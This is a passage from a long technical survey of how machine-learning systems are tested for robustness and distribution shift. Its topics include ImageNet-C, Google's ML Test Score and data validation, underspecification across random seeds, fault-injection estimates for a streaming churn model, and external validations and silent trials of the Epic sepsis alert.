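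*Efficient Zero-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) tested detectors on images altered by ordinary processing, with no attacker involved. After blur, noise, cropping and JPEG compression at three strengths, the AUC of several existing detectors often dropped below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. The paper was also promoting its own detector, which performed best, so a neutral comparison would be welcome. Anyone can run this test in an afternoon, and a platform that plans to use a detector should run it with its own compression settings.

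### Whether artificial damage predicts real trouble

The main objection to all these tests is that a system can learn to handle fog added by software without learning to handle real fog. The best evidence for this objection is the weak correlation of 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) tested classifiers on 1,000 photographs that were blurry to begin with. According to *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), the researchers found them by searching Flickr for ImageNet class names together with the word "blurry". Every technique that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these photographs. But two of the four techniques compared did not help with paintings, sculptures and other renditions of the objects, and none helped with a set of clothing photographs.

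*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) tested models that label every pixel of a street picture, using both artificial corruptions and photographs taken in real adverse conditions. The two sets of scores correlated very strongly, and the paper concluded that "we do not need to go into the wild" to collect such photographs. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) contains the same analysis in nearly the same words, so the two papers are one piece of evidence. It adds that scores on corruptions imitating a particular condition, such as snow, fog or night, also correlate with scores in the real condition.

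A strong correlation between scores on a corruption test and accuracy on shifted data does not show that the corruption test adds anything to the ordinary one, because better models tend to score higher on every test. On ImageNetV2, ordinary accuracy alone predicted the shifted accuracy of standard classifiers almost perfectly. When Taori and colleagues controlled for ordinary accuracy, little correlation remained.

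The findings are consistent if artificial damage predicts the effects of matching real damage and little else. Artificially blurred pictures are a fair test of how a classifier handles real blur, but a poor test of how it handles pictures from a new country or a new kind of shop. Developers should therefore choose alterations that match the conditions they expect in use, and check them against a small set of real examples. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes a complaint that ImageNet-C may instead understate robustness in many uses, because it gives software no chance to adapt to the damage, whereas a camera that spends an hour in fog does.

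Testers can also create a shift without altering the data, by changing which real examples they hold out. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, did this with about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes and programs that predict where road users will go next. In one test, they scored every scene for how much danger it posed to the automated car, trained the programs on the 85% with the lowest scores and tested them on the rest. Another test held out unusual road layouts. A third did alter the data, because it held out scenes with many irrelevant road users and then deleted those road users. In that test, errors in the predicted end points rose by about 20%, compared with less than 1% with a random split. The predicted collision rate fell by 22%, presumably because the scenes contained fewer road users.

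Navarro and colleagues score stability separately from quality, which matters because a predictor can be stable but inaccurate. Their simplest predictor, which received neither the map nor the positions of other road users, was more stable in the third test than three of the four serious models. But even in familiar scenes, its predicted end points were about 11 metres off, compared with 2.4 metres for the best model.

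## Google's checks on its training pipelines

The image and robot tests evaluate one finished model at a time, but many companies keep retraining their models. A system that predicts which advertisements people will click may retrain on new clicks every day, so each model goes into service before anyone has studied the previous one. A fault in the training pipeline can spoil every model it produces, so these companies have to test the pipeline too. Google's engineers have described in detail how they test theirs.

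### Twenty-eight tests and one score

Breck, Cai and colleagues (2017), in *The ML Test Score*, drew up 28 tests from Google's experience with systems such as ad click prediction. They compare training to compiling, the step that turns a programmer's text into a working program. In machine learning the source includes the training data as well as the code, so the data need tests too. The list has four groups of seven tests:

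| Group | Two of its seven tests |
|---|---|
| Data | Inputs fall within expected ranges, such as one to ten feet for an adult's height. Every input improves the predictions. |
| Model | Quality is good enough for each important group of users, such as each country. A much simpler model does not do as well. |
| Infrastructure | Training twice on the same data gives the same model. Engineers can quickly go back to an earlier model. |
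| Monitoring | Inputs have the same values in training and in service. The model in service is not too old. |

Many of the tests come with a procedure. To find out how fast a model goes out of date, a team can serve models of different ages to small groups of users and plot quality against age. To check whether a better test score means happier users, it can serve a deliberately worsened model to a few people and see whether they click or buy less. Another test runs the whole pipeline automatically, from assembling the data to putting the model on a server, because an error in one step may show up only several steps later. For example, a programmer might replace a basic operation in the training library with a faster one. The new model needs the new operation, so servers still running the old code cannot load it.

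A team earns half a point for each test it runs by hand and writes up, and a full point if the test runs automatically and repeatedly. It adds up the points in each of the four groups of tests, and its ML Test Score is the lowest of the four sums. A score of zero means the system is more of a research project than a product. Scores above three and up to five suit systems that a business cannot do without, and scores above five count as exceptional.

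Breck and colleagues chose the lowest sum as the score because they consider all four groups important. Suppose a team has 6 points for data, 5 for the model, 4 for infrastructure and 1 for monitoring. Its average of 4 would look strong, but its score is 1, which indicates possibly serious holes in reliability. The team could double its score by adding one automatic monitoring test, but even a perfect result on the data tests would not change it. Breck and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that an engineer can do useful work without raising the score.

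Within a group, however, every test counts the same, including the one Breck and colleagues call perhaps the most important, which checks whether inputs have the same values in training and in service. A team could skip that test and still score 6, which is "exceptional", by automating the other six tests in its group and six of the seven in every other group.

They also interviewed 36 Google teams about the list. No test was in use at more than 80% of the teams. One team computed its model's inputs with a thousand-line file of code that nobody had tested. Another realised during the interview that it could not tell if its worldwide service was making poor predictions in a single country. Several teams expected the larger services that supplied their data or delivered their results to notice any problem. But a larger service might not check for what a smaller team needs, and a small system's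 errors can go unnoticed in a large system's statistics.

The interviews show that the list finds gaps, even in a company that takes testing seriously. They are weaker evidence that a high score means a reliable system, because the paper does not compare teams' scores with their later failures. The only support for the paper's interpretation of the scores is the engineers' general impressions of the systems.

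### When training and service disagree

One form of training-serving skew occurs when the company's own software prepares a model's inputs differently in training and in service. This often happens because engineers write separate programs to compute the same input, since they want training code that is easy to change and serving code that responds in milliseconds. New inputs are particularly risky because a server can compute them from what users are doing now, but engineers have to reconstruct them from stored records for older training examples.

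Suppose a model's input is the number of apps a person opened last week. The training program counts every opening, while the server counts each app once. The model learns to associate 20 with a keen user, then receives an 8 for the same person. A test on held-out examples would not detect the fault, because the training program also prepared those examples.

To find such faults, Breck and colleagues recommend saving a sample of live inputs with an identifier for each event. Engineers can then compare each saved input with the training example for the same event. The two should be identical, and counting the inputs that differ shows how widespread the problem is. Few teams did this, partly because it is difficult. Google built a shared tool, which can spread that work across the whole company.

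### Checking the data against a schema

*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes a data validation tool that hundreds of Google's product teams used to check several petabytes of data a day. It illustrates the need for the tool with a hypothetical bug. A server requests a number from another system, the request fails for some users, and the server records −1. The model still makes predictions for these users, but worse ones. The next day those records become training data. The training code accepts them because −1 is a valid integer, so nothing crashes and the next model learns from the error.

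The tool mainly checks data against a schema, a written description of what correct data look like. For each input, the schema gives the type (such as text or a whole number), how often it must be present, how many values it may have, and which values are allowed. The tool drafts a schema from an early batch of data. Engineers then correct the draft and store it with their code, where colleagues can review any change.

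When a new batch arrives, the tool computes summary statistics and compares them with the schema. For example, if the schema allows only "phone", "tablet" and "TV" as devices and the batch contains "watch", the tool reports an anomaly and proposes adding "watch" to the list. An engineer accepts the proposal if the company has just launched an app for watches. If the new value is "PHONE", somebody has probably changed the logging code, and the engineer should fix the code instead of changing the schema. Software cannot make this choice because both values break the same rule.

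Engineers also use the schema to stress-test the training code. The tool generates artificial data that fit the schema and runs the code on them. If the code takes the logarithm of an input and the schema permits zero, the run fails, and the engineers learn that the code relies on an assumption missing from the schema.

### Measuring the difference between two batches

Data can obey every rule in a schema and still change a great deal. So the tool also compares batches with each other, such as today's training data with today's serving data. If p_i is the share of value i in one batch and q_i its share in the other, the distance between them is the largest single difference:

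d(p, q) = max |p_i − q_i|, taken over all values i.

Here is an invented example for the device input:

| Device | Training | Serving | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 70% | 64% | 6 points |
| Tablet | 20% | 21% | 1 point |
| TV | 10% | 15% | 5 points |

The distance is 6 points, so with a limit of 5 the engineers get an alarm, and they can see immediately that phones caused it. Zinkevich and colleagues preferred this measure partly because product teams found it hard to choose limits for more sophisticated ones. A team can decide that no device's share should move by more than 5 points, but few people know what limit would be reasonable for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure from information theory.

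Another problem with statistical tests of whether two batches differ is that they flag almost any difference when the batches are large. With a million examples in each batch, a change from 50.0% to 50.2% is statistically significant (nearly three standard errors), although it would rarely affect a model's performance.

The simple measure misses some faults. If the 0.4% of users on games consoles vanish from the serving data, the distance is only 0.4 points, so a limit of 5 points would not catch the loss. The measure also misses values assigned to the wrong users. If a bug gives each user some other user's device, the shares stay the same and the distance is zero. The tool therefore also matches individual training and serving examples and compares them value by value, as Breck and colleagues had recommended.

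Another kind of skew arises even when all the values are correct. A shop's model may score a hundred products, but the shop shows a customer only ten. The shop learns whether the customer wanted those ten and nothing about the other ninety. The next model therefore trains only on products the previous model selected, but has to score all hundred.

The tool's comparisons helped improve the recommender that chooses which apps to show visitors to Google Play, Google's app store. The team discovered that a few inputs were always present in the training data but always missing from the serving logs, so the model had learned to use information it never received in service. When the team removed the discrepancy, installations from the store's main landing page rose by 2% in an A/B test. This is strong evidence that the repair helped, but one case does not show how often such comparisons find problems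 worth fixing.

### Fifty models from one recipe

A pipeline with correct data can still produce models that behave differently from one another. Training usually starts with random values for the model's internal numbers and goes through the examples in random order. The starting values and the order both depend on the random seed, a number that starts the random number generator. Training runs with different seeds produce different models, though the models usually get almost the same score on a held-out test.

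*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), which D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) later published in a journal, calls a pipeline underspecified if it can return many different models that do about equally well on the held-out test. Its experiments show that these models can differ in important ways, so accuracy on that test doesn't determine how the chosen model will behave elsewhere.

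One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic with only two unknowns. Each infected person infects β others per day at first and stays infectious for D days, so early in the epidemic the number of cases grows at a rate of about β − 1/D per day. Suppose health officials measure 10% growth a day. With β = 0.2 and D = 10, the rate is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. With β = 0.6 and D = 2, it is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so both versions fit the early data equally well. But at the peak, about 15% of the population is infected at once in the first version and about 1.5% in the second. More early data of the same kind would hardly help the officials choose between them, but measuring how long people stay infectious would settle it.

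A modern image classifier has millions of unknowns instead of two. D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, the 2015 network, fifty times on ImageNet and changed only the seed. They also took BiT, a larger model that had already learned from 300 million other pictures, and made thirty versions that differed only in the random choices of the last stage of training. Then they tested all of them on ordinary pictures and on the most severe damage in ImageNet-C. The spread in this table is the standard deviation between models, in percentage points:

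| Pictures | ResNet-50 average | Spread | BiT average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 models varied with the seed more than twenty times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. If the scores on pixelated pictures follow a bell curve, most lie between about 15% and 24.5%. The size of the test set cannot explain this spread, because with 50,000 pictures chance moves a score by only about 0.2 points. BiT, which had better training, was far more accurate than ResNet-50 on damaged pictures. Its accuracy varied less with the seed on pixelated pictures but more when the contrast changed.

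### Eye scans, skin photographs and hospital records

D'Amour and colleagues ran similar experiments on medical models. In one, they trained several models with different seeds to detect eye disease caused by diabetes in photographs of the retina. They tested the models on pictures from five types of camera, one of which did not appear in the training data. The models had nearly the same AUC on the ordinary test, but their scores on the unfamiliar camera varied more than that test suggested they would. A clinic with that camera could therefore get a better or worse model depending on the seed, which was not chosen for any medical reason.

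Another pipeline produced models that recognise common skin conditions in photographs. Overall accuracy was stable from seed to seed, but accuracy on individual skin types varied. The evidence here is somewhat weaker. D'Amour and Heller (2021) note in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* that trained laypeople estimated the skin types from photographs, so some of the labels may be wrong. Scores also vary more for small groups of patients. The finding still matters to buyers, who can learn little from a model's overall accuracy about which groups it serves badly.

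The experiment with health records used models meant to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. Hospital records contain signs of the patient's condition, such as the level of creatinine in the blood, which rises when the kidneys fail. They also contain information about how the hospital works, such as when staff drew the blood and which tests a doctor ordered. A model can predict well from this information because doctors order more tests when they are worried, but its predictions may be less accurate in a hospital with different routines.

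To test how much the models relied on such traces, D'Amour and colleagues altered the recorded times and the mix of laboratory tests, then counted how many predictions switched between "at risk" and "not at risk". In two models that differed only in their random seeds, different numbers of predictions switched in each direction, and mostly for different patients. A held-out test in the original hospital could not have shown this difference. Because the altered records only simulated a move to another hospital, the experiment measured what the models depended on but not how many patients a real move would affect.

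### Why held-out accuracy is too weak

All fifty ResNet-50 models would pass an acceptance criterion of, say, 75% accuracy on ordinary pictures. A buyer who also needs the classifier to cope with pixelated pictures could therefore get the best or the worst of the fifty at that task. Raising the criterion to 76% would not help, because the models differ very little on ordinary pictures, and those that do better on them do not necessarily do better on damaged ones.

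This is a different problem from the one with the start-up's blood test, where the data rewarded the wrong rule and models trained from any seed would probably have learned it. In an underspecified pipeline, a model that follows a better rule may score just as well as its rivals on the held-out test, but nothing in the pipeline selects for it over them.

*Predicting is not Understanding* also concludes that performance on familiar data cannot identify the best model for unfamiliar data unless the developer adds further assumptions, such as that a kidney model should depend on blood chemistry and not on the time of day. Its method trains several models to use different patterns in the same data, including patterns that standard training ignores, and then combines what they have learned.

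D'Amour and Heller propose turning such decisions into tests. They want developers to work with experts who know the setting to specify stress tests for any pipeline whose models people will use. If several models are equally accurate on the held-out test, developers can use the stress tests to choose among them without losing ordinary accuracy. For the eye-scan pipeline, they might keep the model that does best on images from a camera they left out of training.

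However, choosing among a pipeline's models helps only as far as they differ. If the ResNet-50 scores on pixelated pictures follow a bell curve, the best of fifty models should reach about 25%, some five points above the average, but it would still get three in four pixelated pictures wrong. To do much better, the developer has to change the training, for instance by adding altered pictures to the data. D'Amour and Heller also recommend such changes.

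Choosing a model is harder when it must meet several requirements. D'Amour and Heller show that a model's result on one kind of damage may be a poor guide to its result on another. If results on three stress tests were completely unrelated, only one model in a thousand would be in the top tenth on all three, so a developer with fifty models would probably have none. Choosing by a small test is also risky. If a stress test contains only forty patients, the top model may have scored best by luck, and the developer needs to test it on new patients to find out how good it is.

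When a company retrains its model every day, a stress test passed yesterday is weak evidence about today's model. Breck and colleagues' list already includes an automatic check that can block a new model before it reaches users, and stress tests would fit naturally there. They also recommend reproducible training, which engineers can move closer to by fixing the random seed. A fixed seed makes faults easier to trace but doesn't ensure that the resulting model is good. To deal with variation between training runs, Breck and colleagues also suggest combining several models, which reduces the influence of any single seed.

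### Language models and their seeds

Most researchers could not afford to repeat the fifty-model experiment with a large language model. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) studies whether language models benefit from a first round of training on artificial data. Its main experiments with three-billion-parameter models used about 1.07 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, so the researchers ran most settings only once and repeated a few with two more random seeds.

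The ordinary models without the artificial data averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a range of tasks, a difference of half a point. Their scores on BLiMP, a grammar test in which a model should prefer the correct sentence of a pair, varied by 1.6 points. Depending on the seed, the artificial data's effect on grammar ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have shown either harm or benefit. The effect on the average of all tasks was much steadier, between +1.7 and +1.9 points.

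*From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) also found mostly stable results. It compared three seeds for each pairing of 34 grammatical phenomena with 96 configurations. The seeds differed by 0.020 or less on the paper's learning scale in half of the pairings, and by 0.160 or less in nine out of ten. For models well above chance, these differences correspond to about one and eight percentage points of accuracy. Most conclusions about grammar would therefore hold with a different seed, but in roughly one pairing in ten the gap was large enough to mislead someone who had trained only one model.

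Researchers can do more training runs with smaller models. For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 models to add to five existing ones, giving ten runs with different random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Comparing the runs let them identify outliers, which are runs that went unusually. A developer with only one run cannot tell whether it is an outlier.

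Larger models may differ less between training runs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much models with different seeds disagree about the next token. Early in training the models quickly became more alike, then diverged. The larger models later slowly became more alike again, but the smaller ones never did. Agreement also came faster and more reliably for frequent tokens and function words such as "the" than for rare tokens and content words. If that holds for larger models too, differences between runs would be hardest to see in everyday language and most likely in specialised vocabulary. These four studies measured language ability and general tasks, so they don't show whether two runs of a large model would behave alike under an application's own stress tests.

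### Testing for the shifts that actually occur

Developers have to write stress tests before release, when they can only guess what will change. After release, the monitoring that Breck and colleagues recommend shows which inputs have changed, but not whether the predictions have become worse. The correct answers needed to check the predictions may come much later. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) simulates a music streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will not renew. In the simulation, 37 days pass before anyone can check a prediction.

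If recorded listening falls, subscribers may be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Alternatively, the step that matches listening records to subscribers may have failed and filled the gaps with zeros, so that subscribers are as loyal as before but the model has false data about them. The recorded numbers can look the same in both cases, but the first may call for retraining the model and the second for repairing the pipeline.

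Existing methods for estimating a model's current performance assume one explanation or the other. Reweighting, the method from the example with rain, gives more weight to older cases with little listening. This is right if the mix of subscribers has changed. Optimal transport pairs new records with similar older ones and carries over the known outcomes, which is right if only the recording has changed. Leest and colleagues tried both on the streaming data. The table gives their average errors in estimating F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when a model finds most of the people who leave and raises few false alarms:

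| What changed | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| More subscribers who listen little | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Listening set to zero for half of the records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well only when its assumption was true. When both changes happened together, engineers would have done better to assume that nothing had changed.

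Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce the two kinds of change separately. If age is now missing from 60% of subscriber records, they take older records with known outcomes, delete the age from 60% of them, and fill the gaps as the pipeline does. They then reweight these records to match current subscribers, using only inputs that the fault has not affected, such as country, and count the deployed model's errors on them. To estimate how much a repair would help, they repeat the test without that fault and compare the error counts. This method is a form of fault injection that uses faults engineers have just observed rather than ones they imagined beforehand. Because it tests the deployed model itself, it also detects any weakness to these faults that came from that model's seed.

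The researchers tested the method on fifteen public datasets, to which they added faults such as missing values, stale data and changed units. With missing values in the subscription data, their estimates of accuracy were off by an average of 13.5 percentage points when they assumed no change, 4.9 with reweighting alone, and 3.0 with the combined method. The combined method usually had the smallest error, but for F1 on loans with missing values, assuming no change had a slightly smaller one (2.9 points against 3.4).

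A simulation of twelve weeks at the streaming service, with five faults, shows how such estimates could guide repairs. In week 6, many records failed to match subscriber profiles, but repairing this would have helped little, and an error in the table of payment types mattered more. In week 9, the combined method correctly identified fixing the currency units as the most valuable repair, whereas the same test without reweighting suggested that this would do slight harm. In week 12, updating some stale listening data would have lowered F1 because the model would have missed more of the people who left, even though it would have raised fewer false alarms.

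These results come from favourable conditions. The researchers added the faults themselves, and in the main experiments they told the method which faults were present. When there were four faults at once and they told the method about only some of them, its estimates became less accurate but remained useful on average. In practice, engineers would first have to notice each fault and keep the records needed to reproduce it.

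The method also missed a sharp drop in the model's performance in week 8 of the simulation. The added faults had not caused the drop, but the share of subscribers who left had nearly doubled in a week. The cause may have been concept shift, meaning that similar subscribers had become more likely to leave. If so, reweighting older records could not have reproduced the change, and the company would have had to wait for the new outcomes.

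## Sepsis alerts and silent trials in hospitals

D'Amour and colleagues tested kidney models on records they had altered, and found that the models relied partly on traces of hospital routine, such as which tests a doctor had ordered. A sepsis alert used at hundreds of US hospitals has shown a similar weakness with real patients. Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. One in three patients who die in a hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. A reliable alert would be valuable because early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't tell at first whether a patient has sepsis.

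### What the Epic Sepsis Model predicts

Epic Systems sells the record-keeping software that more than half of US hospitals use. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which takes data from a patient's electronic record several times an hour and returns a score from 0 to 100. The model is a logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each item of data by a fixed weight and turns the sum into a risk of sepsis. Each hospital picks the threshold score that sets off an alert. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8.

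Epic developed and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, where guessing would give 0.5.

Computing an AUC requires knowing which patients had sepsis and when it began. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. It dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Karandeep Singh, who helped to evaluate the model at Michigan, concluded that Epic had built it to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. A patient whose sepsis everyone missed would have counted as not having it, even though such patients most need an alert.

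### The validation at Michigan Medicine

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 27,697 adults who had 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a patient as having sepsis if the patient met the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or had a diagnosis code for sepsis together with two signs of inflammation and one of organ failure within six hours. They used these criteria instead of Epic's definition of sepsis.

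By this definition the AUC was 0.63. In a hundred pairs, each with one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the patient with sepsis would get the higher score about 63 times. With an alert threshold of six, the results were:

- Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%).
- The model set off alerts in 6,971 stays (18%).
- It missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%), so its sensitivity, the share of cases it caught, was 33%.

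The model caught 843 sepsis cases with 6,971 alerts. Only 12% of the alerts were right, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Many of the patients with sepsis whom the model caught were already getting treatment. Only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, which is one for every 38 alerts.

### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company called the study's configuration hypothetical and argued that hospitals have to tune the model before using it. Epic said a threshold of six suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while doctors and nurses on a ward need a higher threshold with fewer false alarms. It also said doctors might have missed the 183 patients without the model.

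The argument about thresholds does not explain the low AUC, because the AUC takes every threshold into account. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would then have missed more than the 67% of cases it already missed. Six was also a reasonable choice, since it lies within Epic's recommended range and a committee at Michigan Medicine had picked it for the hospital's own alerts. Epic's point about the 183 patients is stronger. Whether finding them justifies 6,971 alerts depends on how long each check takes and whether staff still respond to an alert that is usually wrong.

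The main disagreement was over what to predict. Singh said that "Epic isn't wrong in their analysis" and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. Both tests used hospital records as inputs but defined the correct answer differently, so a buyer can't directly compare 0.83 with 0.63. The Michigan definition is closer to what a hospital wants to know.

### Scores from before treatment began

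Even a correct alert is of little use if the doctor has already ordered antibiotics. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, therefore asked how well the model did before anyone had acted. They used 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine, 4.9% of them with sepsis. For each stay they took the model's highest score up to a cut-off time, and they repeated the calculation with three cut-offs:

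| Scores counted | AUC | Cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until doctors also began to test for or treat sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

With the earliest cut-off, an alert was right 5% of the time, about the same as picking patients at random. The difference between the cut-offs matters because in 85% of sepsis cases, doctors ordered fluids, antibiotics, a blood culture or a test for lactate (a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen) before the patient met the criteria.

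The model's inputs included antibiotics, so the score can rise because a doctor already suspects sepsis and has prescribed them. Researchers call this label leakage, meaning that information about the answer gets into the inputs. The model then does well in a test on old records but adds nothing to what the doctor at the bedside already suspects.

The Epic model's AUC fell partly because the record contains less data early in a stay. The median patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders when treatment began and 79 on meeting the criteria. To separate this effect from the model's reliance on doctors' orders, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model using only vital signs, nursing scores, demographic data and past visits. Its AUC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51, but Epic's fell further. Lack of data therefore probably accounts for much of the drop, and reliance on doctors' behaviour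 for some of the rest. An order for a lactate test is only a rough sign that a doctor has recognised sepsis, so the earliest cut-off may be slightly too strict.

### One model, many hospitals

Outside evaluations of the first Epic model have found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Differences in method explain some of that range. Kamran and colleagues found 0.47 for scores before treatment, and a study that identified sepsis from diagnosis codes found 0.83.

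The Epic sepsis model's performance also varies by hospital. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and mid-2022. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other conditions in very sick people, so the model may be most useful in hospitals with milder cases.

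As with the screening test in the first section, the share of alerts that are right also depends on how common the disease is. Suppose an alert has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, which means that it stays silent for 90% of the patients without the disease. Among 1,000 patients it would do as follows:

| | 10% are ill | 2% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 80 | 16 |
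| Healthy patients | 900 | 980 |
| False alerts | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 80/170 = 47% | 16/114 = 14% |

If s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and p the share of patients who are ill, then

share of alerts that are right = s·p / (s·p + (1 − c)(1 − p)).

For 47% of its alerts to be correct, a hospital where 2% of patients are ill would need an alert with a specificity of about 98%. The AUC does not show the difference, because it compares ill patients with healthy ones and does not depend on the number of each.

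The example is pure label shift, meaning that only the sepsis rate changes, but the nine-hospital study shows that real hospitals differ in other ways too. More sepsis raises the share of correct alerts, but hospitals with more sepsis also tend to have sicker patients, and the model makes more mistakes on those patients. Hospitals have to measure the net effect because they can't work it out from the developer's figures.

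### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of using one fixed formula, and hospitals can train it on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had adapted it in this way. They set the threshold at each site so that alerts caught 60% of the sepsis cases:

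| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Threshold needed | Specificity | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

The model was best at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it at MetroHealth, but its alerts there were right less often than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. Michigan and Emory had fairly similar rates of sepsis, but alerts at Emory were right almost twice as often because specificity was higher there. The thresholds differ so much that one hospital could not safely copy another's. If Michigan had adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

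The new version beat the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84, and 7 to 14% of its alerts were correct. The new version still had AUCs from 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. In 2025 Currey and Tarabichi reported a similar gain in the emergency department of a hospital that serves many poor patients, where the new version had an AUC of 0.90 and the old one had 0.77.

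One exclusion makes the alerts look more effective than they might be for patients. The researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against relying on scores from that hour unless a blood count is available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the alerts there caught about 42% of cases instead of 60%.

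As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### The silent trial as an acceptance environment

The test at four health systems took place while the new alerts were live, which leaves some doubt about its figures. It counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, and the patient then counts as a correct prediction. The effect was probably small, because the new alerts replaced existing ones and Wong, Currey and colleagues found no change in the rate of sepsis after the switch. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

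A hospital that has not yet switched on an alert is in a better position because it can first test the model on its own patients in a silent trial, before any doctor sees a score. This is the closest a hospital can get to an acceptance environment, since the patients, machines and record-keeping are real and a failure harms nobody.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, did this with the revised Epic model at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern United States. They trained it on about 250,000 of the group's earlier encounters and let it score patients for over five months in 2024, which gave 198,494 encounters. Then they compared its scores with three established definitions of sepsis:

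| Definition and main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3, for clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1, for reports on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event, for public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The largest count is about two and a half times the smallest, for the same patients in the same months. A hospital therefore has to choose its definition before the trial, because otherwise it could pick whichever gives the best score.

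Under the Sepsis-3 definition and with a threshold of nine, the alerts would have caught 82% of cases and flagged 21% of all encounters, and 11% of the alerts would have been correct. The first version at Michigan flagged a similar share of stays, and a similar share of its alerts were correct, but it caught only 33% of cases. The patients and definitions differ, so this is a loose comparison, but sensitivity improved greatly while the burden of false alarms hardly changed. At every threshold the researchers tested, at most 50% of alerts were correct.

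The high AUC in the trial came partly from patients whom doctors would not have worried about. About two thirds of the encounters were people whom the emergency department sent home, and almost none of them had sepsis. Giving low scores to patients like these raises a model's AUC. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75. The AUC also fell to 0.75 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first lactate test, although excluding scores from after blood cultures or antibiotics did not cause a similar drop.

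Hospitals can also use silent trials to prepare a system for use. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how a British hospital trust tested software that looks for signs of lung cancer in chest X-rays. The trust first ran the software without showing radiologists its outputs, then used the results to configure it and to prepare its safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use.

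### Repairing the hydronephrosis model

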